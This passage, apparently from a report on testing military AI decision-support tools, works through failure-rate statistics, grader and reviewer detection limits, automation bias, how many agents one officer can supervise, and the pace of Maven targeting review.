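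Fixing faults during testing doesn't remove the limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined test data from a command-and-control system whose developers tried to repair each fault they found. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures.

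Kalra and Paddock (2016) raised the same problem for driverless cars. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance.

Most military AI doesn't need to be as reliable as an airliner's flight controls. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because armed forces must also weigh the danger from the enemy. But even a low failure rate can matter when a system is used heavily. If headquarters around the world receive 1,000 proposals a day from the tool, a failure rate of 0.1% means one unacceptable proposal a day on average.

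So statistical testing can still be useful despite the classic results. Ashmore (2014), writing at the UK's defence research laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends such testing while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. When people must judge outputs one by one, claims of 1% look practical to test and claims of 0.1% look possible to test for important systems, but anything much lower needs other evidence.

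### Ways to lower the number

Simulation can supply extra trials if the simulated operations are realistic, but it saves work only if software can also judge the results.

Some claims don't need a sample. For example, developers could add a rule that blocks any proposal to move a screening unit unless the commander has received a warning. Testers would then check the rule and the software that enforces it instead of sampling thousands of proposals. The Department of Defense recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a stated property, as a complement to physical testing. Richard and colleagues find this approach promising for limits on what an agent may do, but warn that a mission goal in ordinary language is too vague for such a proof. The rule can protect the screening unit even if the rest of the plan is unsound.

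Prior evidence can reduce the number of new trials needed. If earlier results counted as 200 clean trials, the programme would need only 99 more to support the 1% claim. It is hard to decide how many trials the earlier results should count as, especially if the system has changed since.

Experts will probably have to make some of these judgments. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that such judgments need a formal treatment of the expert's own doubt. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that the tool fails less than 1% of the time, but can't say how badly it would perform otherwise. In the worst case, the tool would always fail if the expert were wrong. The overall chance of failure would then be almost 6%, so a cautious official can't simply use the expert's 1%. Littlewood and Strigini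 accept that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims of extreme reliability.

Programmes can also reduce the number of trials they need by claiming less. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that claims must be explicit because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. With a narrower claim, testers use the same formula but may have to apply it fewer times. If the tool is meant for ten kinds of operation, showing a failure rate below 1% in each kind takes 2,990 clean trials in total. Limiting the tool to two kinds cuts this to 598.

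A programme could instead run 299 trials across all ten kinds, in proportion to how often each occurs, and claim an average failure rate below 1%. But if one kind makes up 5% of the tool's work, the tool could fail there 15% of the time and still meet that average. The average would therefore give little assurance to a headquarters that depends on the tool for that kind of operation.

The driverless-car industry limits its claims by declaring in what weather, on what roads and at what speeds a car may operate. Richard and colleagues suggest a similar approach for command-and-control tools, but caution that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance and that an enemy will try to push the tools outside the declared conditions.

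### Runs by AI agents

If a claim concerns an agent's final proposal, testers should count the whole run as one trial, even if the agent took forty steps to produce it. The steps aren't independent, because each one affects the next and an early mistake can spoil the rest. A grader may still have to read all forty steps to judge the run.

The same agent can also give different results when it repeats the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this on 500 software-repair tasks. They ran twelve combinations of model, settings and supporting software ten times each, using three openly available language models, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between each combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An apparent improvement of two or three points could therefore be luck.

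Small differences near the start of a run can change its outcome. In one case, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. This happened even though the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. A low temperature can also change what testers are measuring. One model's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when the researchers set its temperature to zero.

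The experiment also shows why repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about the agent's overall success rate. One agent succeeded in 34.4% of its attempts. If it had the same chance on every task, it would succeed in all five attempts on about 0.5% of tasks. It did so on 15.5%, because it almost always solved some tasks and almost never solved others. Runs of the same task therefore tend to have similar results, much as trials with the same officer do.

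Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the full set for each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. Nine runs of 500 tasks produce 4,500 results. Software can check computer code, but if people had to spend half an hour judging each result, ten graders would need seven and a half weeks per agent. Any improvement they found would be established only for those 500 tasks.

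A programme can't safely take these numbers from someone else's test. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) gives similar calculations for methods that improve agents automatically. To detect a difference of 3.4 points, the median margin in nine published papers, researchers would need five independent runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench v2.1. To detect a difference of 1.2 points, they would need 33 to 181 runs, depending on which of four benchmarks they used. A programme needs a pilot with its own tool and tasks to learn how much the results vary.

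When agents work in teams, the variation between runs may be larger than the effect their designers hope to measure. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than that variation.

The formula is even less reliable if the reallocation tool remembers earlier trials, because a mistake in the third can affect the thirtieth, and the tool's failure rate may change during the test. Richard and colleagues describe a method that keeps the model, settings, tools and starting memory the same for every run. This makes the trials easier to compare, but the results apply to a tool with that starting memory, and one that has been used in a headquarters for six months may behave differently.

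Butler and Finelli noted in 1993 that a system whose failure rate changes over time needs more testing, because testers have to estimate the rate at each point of interest. Testers of the reallocation tool could save copies of its memory when it is new, after a month and after six months, and test each copy. Supporting the 1% claim for all three would take 897 clean trials instead of 299. Those trials would still cover only one history of use, and the tool would have different memories at another headquarters.

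## How much can one person review or supervise before quality falls?

Recording no failures in 299 trials supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1% only if the graders would have noticed a failure. Graders work at a limited speed and make mistakes. Testers need to know how often graders pass a bad proposal or reject a sound one before they can rely on the count.

### Correcting a test for missed failures

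Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of failures that a grader catches. If the tool fails at rate *p*, graders record failures at the lower rate *dp*. Testers can therefore replace *p* with *dp* in the formula for failure-free trials:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *dp*)

If a tool fails in 1% of trials and graders catch 70% of those failures, they would record failures in only 0.7% of trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the tool fails less than 1% of the time would then take 427 trials with no recorded failures, instead of the 299 needed if graders caught every failure. The table again assumes half an hour per judgement.

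| Share of failures that graders catch | Clean trials for the 1% claim | Grader hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 150 |
| 90% | 332 | 166 |
| 70% | 427 | 214 |
| 50% | 598 | 299 |
| 30% | 998 | 499 |

If graders catch 70% of failures and testing stops at 299 trials, testers can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.4%.

The correction assumes that graders catch every kind of failure at the same rate. If the missing 30% are all of one kind that no grader recognises, more trials will only produce more failures that the graders miss.

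Graders can also make a good tool fail by wrongly rejecting its proposals. If they reject 1% of sound proposals by mistake, even a perfect tool has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a rejection. Someone has to recheck each rejection before it counts as a failure. This takes little time because there are few rejections, but a careless reviewer can excuse real failures.

### Long watches and rare failures

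According to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was asked in 1943 to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double step, which participants had to report. In his 1948 results, they missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half-hours. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for two hours.

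*The vigilance decrement*, a survey of 75 years of this research, shows that other laboratories found similar declines with about 30 signals an hour. In one early experiment, people also responded more slowly as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on, and an interruption after 40 minutes helped. Breaks should also help an officer watching a live feed of agents' actions, because the job is similar. But they reduce the hours each officer can spend watching, though the officer may be able to do other useful work in between.

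Grading written proposals is easier in one respect than watching for brief signals, because a proposal stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for examining medical images. But people also miss rare things that stay in front of them.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools among overlapping, partly transparent pictures of objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

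Experts can also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped 50 cancers and 50 normal cases into a hospital's breast-screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

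The rarest targets may be the hardest to find. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

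Graders may therefore become less reliable as the tool improves. Suppose a programme trains its graders on a set of examples, half of them failures, finds that they catch 93% of the failures, and plans 321 trials on that basis. If their detection rate falls to 70% when failures are rare, as it did in the picture search, the programme will need 427 trials.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* suggests that, in some circumstances, people who keep answering "no" can get into the habit of pressing the key too soon. An undo button would help them correct those mistakes. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled earlier experiments to examine how people change the amount of evidence they require before reporting a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily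 missed due to mind wandering*, mainly attributed the misses to drifting attention, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways that Wolfe and others tried to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was giving searchers short bursts of trials with many targets and telling them whether they had been right, and it also produced more false alarms.

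Nearly all this evidence comes from studies of people searching pictures. The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings that drivers notice road hazards less often when hazards are rare. But judging whether a plan leaves an attack without cover takes reasoning as well as attention, so staff officers may miss more or fewer failures than radiologists do.

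### Relying on the machine's answer

The people in those experiments worked without automated advice. Officers who use the reallocation tool see its answer before they form their own, which can lead them to check less.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two problems. Complacency means checking an automated system too little. It appeared when people had other tasks to attend to, and practice alone did not cure it. Automation bias means following wrong advice from a system, or failing to act because the system raised no alarm. It affected experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. A headquarters therefore can't assume that assigning higher-ranking officers will prevent automation bias.

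The quality of supervision also depends on how much the machine does. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed. This was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing what to do. A display of each unit's readiness only analyses information, whereas the reallocation tool recommends an action.

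Recent research suggests that adding a person to an AI system doesn't always help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations did better when the people were more accurate than the AI when working alone, presumably because they could tell when to overrule it.

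In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a more military task, identifying aircraft. Some participants received advice from an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, but if officers behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI could make some of them less careful.

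Language models may make over-reliance worse. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that developers tune many of these models to keep users engaged, which can encourage people to defer to the models.

### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose two graders each catch 70% of failures, and their misses are independent. Both will miss a given failure 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91%. Supporting the 1% claim then takes 328 clean trials, instead of 427 with one grader.

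But the pair has to make 656 judgements, and a single grader could support the same claim with 427. If software can easily produce new proposals, running more trials with one grader each takes about a third less grading time. Using two graders is worth the extra time when trials are scarce, for example when each one uses up part of an exercise, or when missing one particular failure would have serious consequences.

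The second grader adds less if both miss the same things. Suppose each still catches 70% of failures, but half of what each misses is a kind of failure that neither can recognise. Together they catch 82%. A third grader with the same training would raise this to about 85%, and adding more like them would not raise it further.

In 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade when they meant to hit a Yugoslav supply agency. The essay *Kill Chain*, drawing on a book by the former Navy intelligence officer Jon Lindsay, explains that analysts had the agency's street address and worked out its position from outdated maps. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's database of facilities did not include the change. Several reviews missed the error because each relied on the one before.

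On 28 February 2026, American forces struck a school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 170 people, mainly children. The same essay reports that a database entry at least a decade old still listed the school as a military site. A month after the strike, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the Pentagon was investigating whether its targeting software had played a part. Whatever the investigation finds, even ten officers could all have confirmed the target if they checked it against the same database, while a single officer with a recent photograph or a list of schools might have stopped the strike.

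A second reviewer therefore helps most when that person has different information or a different outlook. *Kill Chain* cites a study of the air operations centre in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where British officers led some shifts. They worked under tighter rules and reconsidered strikes more often than American officers did. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage, but they were slower. The British officers may also have had easier cases, since targets were not randomly assigned to shifts.

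Testers often check graders by measuring how often two of them agree. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI had experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare pieces of work without knowing which came from a model. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. If each comparison had a right answer and the experts made mistakes independently, each expert was right about 82% of the time. But many of the comparisons probably had no single right answer, and the same is true of many military plans.

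A high agreement rate can also be misleading when graders reject very few proposals. Suppose two graders read the same 1,000 proposals and each rejects ten, but only five of those rejections are the same. They agree on 99% of the proposals, mostly because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.5 here, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

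The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failures both graders missed. The second grader found ten failures, and the first found five of those, so the first probably catches about half. Together they found 15 different failures. If each catches half, there were about 20 in total, and both graders missed about five. This estimate assumes that every rejection was correct and that the graders' misses are unrelated. If they tend to miss the same failures, they missed more than this.

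### Supervising several systems at once

A grader can set a proposal aside and return to it later, but an officer supervising systems in operation can't, because the systems keep acting while the officer is busy elsewhere.

Robotics researchers call the number of systems one person can handle *fan-out*. They calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a system can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to deal with it. While one system works alone, the operator can attend to others, so:

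fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a system can run alone for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can handle seven. That leaves no slack, because attending to all seven takes 210 seconds, the length of each system's full cycle. A single long interruption would make every other system wait.

A corrected formula adds the waiting time to the interaction time:

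fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 30 seconds of waiting at each interaction, the operator's capacity falls from seven systems to four.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) used simulated drones to study the delays that occur when a drone has to wait for its operator. A drone might wait because the operator was dealing with another one, needed time to understand the new situation, or hadn't noticed that it needed help. Including these delays reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the main cause.

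The delays still cut capacity by 36% when the drones handled most matters themselves and the operator stepped in only for exceptions. That reduction would leave four of the seven systems above, and the earlier, larger one would leave two. Both percentages come from one simulation of identical drones that worked independently of each other, so they can't be used to predict how many AI agents an officer could supervise.

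Agents may be harder to supervise than those drones. Richard and colleagues warn that an agent's opacity, changes over time and delegation of work make it harder for an operator to know what it is doing and leave less time to intervene. If an agent could run alone for only 120 seconds and each intervention took 45 seconds, with the same 30-second wait, one officer could handle two agents.

Fan-out also measures only how many systems an operator can keep running. An officer might keep seven agents busy but miss half of their mistakes. The span of supervision therefore needs a quality standard, such as catching 90% of serious errors. Testers could have the same officers supervise two, four, six and eight agents, with known errors planted among the agents' actions. The span would be the largest number of agents at which the officers still met the standard.

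Any measured limit on how much one person can supervise would apply only to the way of dividing the work that was tested. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a ground vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the roads ahead. In some versions a person had to approve the AI's choice, in others the person could veto it, and in others the AI could overrule the person. Changing only this arrangement significantly changed the results. The performance of some human-AI teams did not fall between that of the AI alone and that of the human alone. The simulation used simple rules to represent the humans, so it shows that the arrangement can matter but not which one suits real officers.

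### Reviewing targets at operational speed

The clearest public figures on how fast military staff work with AI concern the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sensors, marks possible targets and helps staff send them to the units that will fire. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. Using it, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders then hoped that firing units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss.

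*Kill Chain* combines the two figures. A thousand decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds, or one every 72 seconds for each of 20 people if they share the work evenly. The arithmetic is right, but Probasco doesn't say the same 20 people would make all the decisions. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions, while NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* describes it as sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe.

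The average also doesn't show how the staff might divide their time. If 20 people spent ten seconds dismissing each of 900 objects, they would have ten and a half minutes for each of the remaining 100. If three people had to approve every decision in turn, each would have 24 seconds per decision.

Newer figures come from the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), citing the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reported that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Washington think tank CSIS's guide *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, stated under oath that AI had helped strike 2,000 targets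 in 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. After three weeks the pace was 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

The number of people who reviewed these targets isn't public. To make the rates comparable, the last column below assumes 20 people were on duty around the clock and shows how much time each target would get.

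| Reported rate | What it counts | Staff time per item with 20 on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions (Army goal) | 72 seconds |
| 5,000 a day | Targets Maven can process | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | Targets struck on the first day | 29 minutes |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets struck | 58 minutes |
| 300 to 500 a day | Targets struck after three weeks | 58 to 96 minutes |

The strike rates alone therefore don't prove that staff had too little time to check. The Army's goal is 24 times the first day's rate. But staff also have to consider targets they decide not to strike, and urgent cases can arrive together.

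Two accounts suggest much less time per target. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which builds Maven, said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about a thousand targets for the 2003 war. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day with no days off, each target took about five minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product. A personal website, *Killing More with Less Using AI*, reports that one analyst can process about 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds and one every two minutes, but these figures need confirmation.

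The military replies that people still decide. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, as saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Another defence is that staff no longer have to assemble each case from scratch. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that before this technology, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. CSIS accepts this argument and concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without reducing the quality of the analysis.

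Cukor's figures partly support the argument. If gathering data took 97% of each hour, analysis took the other 108 seconds. Removing all the gathering would let staff work about 33 times faster without cutting analysis time. But doing the same work with 20 people instead of 2,000 is a hundredfold gain. Either analysis time fell too, or the 2,000 included people who did other jobs, which seems likely for a cell that size. Cukor's figures were also a rough recollection. To settle the point, the military would have to publish how often reviewers catch errors at each speed, and CSIS gives no such figure.

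In American military tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with about 84% for human analysts, according to Tech Brew. An analyst who accepted every label would therefore have done worse than one who worked without the software. Maven has probably improved since then.

Manson describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the system had flagged each target. This single anecdote closely matches the experiments on complacency. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports concern that officers who are supposed to review every target may rely too much on the system. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval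 may not be enough to keep people in control.

*Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a minimum review time of five seconds for lethal decisions that aren't urgent. Defences against incoming shells and missiles would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule when operations required it. The rule would prevent instant approval, but twenty people could still make 14,400 decisions an hour, so it would hardly slow the Army's plan. The search experiments also suggest that making people wait does not by itself make them notice more.

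### Testing oversight with planted errors

A headquarters can't tell whether its officers are checking the tool properly from how often they approve its proposals. In the earlier example of Tool A, officers rejected 10 wrong proposals and 19 sound ones out of 1,000, which gave them an approval rate of 97.1% and 59 failures. Another group that rejected 29 proposals, all of them wrong, would have the same approval rate but only 21 failures.

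A rising approval rate is also hard to interpret, because reviewers may be approving out of habit. Review times help a little. They can show that a plan was approved too quickly for anyone to have read it, such as a ten-page plan approved in two seconds, but they can't confirm that a reviewer who took longer read the plan.

Testers can directly measure how well officers review proposals by inserting some that they know to be wrong and counting how many the officers catch, as the researchers did with the radiologists. They should also track some proposals that they know to be sound, to find out how often officers reject those. These two rates are the unknowns in the formula for the team's failure rate.

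The planted errors have to be about as rare as real ones, or officers will watch more closely than usual. At a rate of 1%, a separate test with 100 planted errors needs 10,000 proposals, which would take officers 5,000 hours to review at half an hour each. Planting the errors in the headquarters' daily work adds far less review time, because officers have to review the other proposals anyway. A headquarters that handles 1,000 proposals a day could plant ten errors a day and reach 100 in ten days.

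If officers catch 70 of the 100, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 79%. A cautious programme would assume 60% and plan 498 clean trials instead of 427 for the 1% claim. The range is wider if a few officers account for most of the misses.

Testers also need to plant different kinds of error. A proposal to send a unit to the middle of a lake tests whether officers are paying attention. A proposal that relies on a unit's position from yesterday tests whether they check against anything besides the tool's own data. If every officer misses the second kind of error, they need another source of information more than they need another reviewer.

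Planting errors in the material being reviewed measures how many errors reviewers catch, but there is less evidence that it helps them catch more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not help readers find more cancers than having two people screen each case.

Planted errors are also dangerous in live operations, because someone may act on them. For a tool that moves units, software could withdraw a planted proposal as soon as an officer approved it. For weapons, testers would be wiser to use exercises or recordings of past operations, although officers who know that nobody can be hurt may not check targets the way they would in a war.

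## What can sampling save, and what does it leave untested?

If a headquarters receives 1,000 proposals a day from the reallocation tool, ten graders can judge only about one in twelve. Testers therefore have to choose which proposals the graders see, and how they choose determines what they can claim afterwards.

### Random samples

The simplest method gives every case the same chance of selection. The number of trials needed then doesn't depend on how much work the tool does. Graders need 299 clean trials to support a 1% claim whether the tool makes 30,000 proposals a year or 30 million.

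The claim covers only the average over the cases that testers could have drawn. Suppose they draw from a year of exercises in which all the communications links worked, but in a war, links would be down for 10% of proposals. A clean sample would show that the tool fails less than 1% of the time on the other 90%. If the tool always failed when links were down, its wartime failure rate could still be almost 11%. Drawing more cases from the same exercises would not reveal the problem.

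Rare situations get few trials even when testers include them in the pool they sample from. If a situation makes up 1% of the tool's work, a random sample of 299 proposals contains about three examples on average and has a 5% chance of containing none. Three trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% in that situation.

### More trials where failures matter

Testers can make sure they see enough dangerous cases by sorting the tool's work into groups, or strata, and deciding how many trials each group gets. They then weight each group's failure rate by its share of the real work. Some invented figures show how:

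| Type of proposal | Share of the tool's work | Trials | Failures | Failure rate | Share × failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine moves in the rear | 90% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Moves near the front | 8% | 200 | 4 | 2% | 0.16% |
| Moves of screening units | 2% | 200 | 20 | 10% | 0.20% |
| All proposals | 100% | 600 | 25 | | 0.81% |

If testers ignored the weights, they would estimate a failure rate of 4.2% (25 failures in 600 trials), which is about five times too high. Applying the weights gives them an estimate for the whole tool and a separate one for screening units.

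Putting two-thirds of the trials into a tenth of the work made the average less precise. The standard error of the 0.81% average is 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for a random sample of the same size. Testers who cared only about the average would put almost 80% of the trials into routine moves. They could then match the random sample's precision with about 490 trials, but they would need a pilot study to find the right split.

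Leaving out a group can do more damage than dividing the trials badly. If testers forget screening units, the other two groups give an average failure rate of 0.62%, and applying that rate to the whole tool assumes that the forgotten moves fail as rarely as the rest. The true average could be anywhere from 0.61%, if those moves never fail, to 2.61%, if they always do. A commander who saw only the 0.62% would not know that the tool gets one in ten screening moves wrong.

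The weights can also go out of date. If routine moves fell to 70% of the work in a war, while moves near the front rose to 20% and moves of screening units rose to 10%, the same results would give an average of 1.75%. Testers can recalculate the average without new grading if they kept the results for each group.

All of this depends on sorting the cases correctly. Richard and colleagues describe two standard techniques that depend on it too. Equivalence partitioning tests one representative of each class of input, and boundary value analysis concentrates tests at the edges between classes. Both assume that members of a class behave alike. That assumption fails for the maintenance and screening moves, which look the same in the tool's data.

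### Stopping early

Sequential testing lets testers stop as soon as the results are clear. The statistician Abraham Wald set out the best-known method in 1945. An international standard, BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, defines such plans by two points, one to protect producers of acceptable goods and one to protect buyers from unacceptable goods. In an example from Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, the expected failure rate is 1% and a rate of 5% is too high.

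After each trial, testers calculate how much better the results fit a 5% failure rate than a 1% rate. With *f* failures and *s* successes, the ratio is:

*L* = (0.05 / 0.01)ᶠ × (0.95 / 0.99)ˢ

Each failure multiplies *L* by five, and each success reduces it by about 4%. If testers accept a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, they pass the tool when *L* falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19, and fail it when *L* reaches 19. Otherwise they run another trial. Without any failures, the number of successes needed to pass is:

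*s* = ln 19 / ln(0.99 / 0.95) ≈ 71.4

The tool therefore passes after 72 clean trials. A failure does not end the test, but it adds 40 trials to the number needed.

| Failures so far | Tool passes at trial | Tool fails if this many failures occur by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 112 | – |
| 2 | 152 | 8 |
| 3 | 192 | 48 |

A plan with a fixed number of trials and the same two risks needs 181 trials and allows four failures. Wald's test takes about 110 trials on average if the true failure rate is 1%, and about 80 if it is 5%. Tools with failure rates between those two take longest, and some need more than 181 trials. iSixSigma, a quality-management website, reports savings of around 50% from early uses of the method.

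Passing this test shows that the results fit a failure rate of 1% much better than one of 5%, but not that the tool fails less than 1% of the time. A tool with a true failure rate of 2.5% would pass about half the time. On their own, 72 clean trials support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 4.1%. It takes 299 clean trials to support a claim that it is below 1%.

Testers could use Wald's test to check the 1% claim by setting the unacceptable failure rate at 1% and the acceptable rate at, for example, 0.2%. Even without a failure, the tool would then need 366 trials to pass, which is more than 299. A sequential plan lets a good tool recover from an unlucky failure, but it also gives a bad tool more chances to pass. In the original plan, a tool that fails 5% of the time has a 2.5% chance of passing at trial 72 and a 1.2% chance of passing at trial 112. Later chances bring the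 total to about 5%.

Testers who keep checking the results without a plan that limits the total risk of error lose control of that risk. To show that a failure rate is below 5%, they can choose in advance to allow no failures in 59 trials, one in 93, two in 124, three in 153 or four in 181. Each of these tests on its own carries about a 5% risk of passing a tool that fails 5% of the time. But if testers start with the shortest test and extend it to the next length whenever the tool has too many failures to pass, the risk rises to about 12% by the fifth test. If they report only the last test, readers can't tell that the tool had five chances to pass.

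Wald's method suits grading stored outputs better than exercises with people, because someone has to judge each trial before the testers know whether to run the next, and exercises take place on fixed dates. A guide from RAC, a reliability-engineering centre, also covers two-stage plans, in which testers run a second batch of trials only if the first gives an unclear result. A programme could then cancel the second exercise if the first gave a clear result, but it would still have to keep the officers available until someone had judged the first batch.

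### Covering combinations

Some failures occur only when several conditions coincide. The tool might handle a late fuel report or a broken communications link alone, but not both together. Ten such yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 possible combinations, and grading them all would take 512 hours.

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of settings for any two or three conditions, rather than for all the conditions together. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide for the American standards institute NIST, shows that 13 tests are enough to cover every combination of settings for any three out of ten conditions. So few are enough because each test covers one combination for each of the 120 possible groups of three conditions. Grading the 13 tests would take six and a half hours.

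Combinatorial testing works if few failures need many conditions at once. In a NASA database system, a single condition triggered 67% of failures, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. Across the systems that NIST studied, no failure needed more than six. But Kuhn and colleagues warn that tests covering only pairs of conditions may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more. Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues claim in *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* (2024) that the method can detect nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

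*Introduction to Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, 2011) gives a larger example, a system with 34 on-off switches. Testing every combination of settings would take about 17 billion tests. But 33 tests are enough if no failure involves more than three switches, and 85 are enough if none involves more than four.

The 17 billion is correct, because 34 on-off switches have 2³⁴, or 17,179,869,184, possible combinations. The 33 tests are enough to cover every group of three switches, but fewer would do. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives formulas showing that all pairs of the 34 switches need 8 tests and all groups of three need at least 16. It also gives 12 tests as the exact minimum for groups of three among nine switches. Testers can build up from those 12 by giving each switch a twin. Each twin matches its partner in the original 12 tests and has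 the opposite setting in 6 more, so 18 tests cover 18 switches. Doubling again adds 8 tests, so 26 tests cover 36 switches, which is more than the 34 needed. The statistician Ulrike Grömping has noted that some of NIST's published test sets are substantially larger than the best known.

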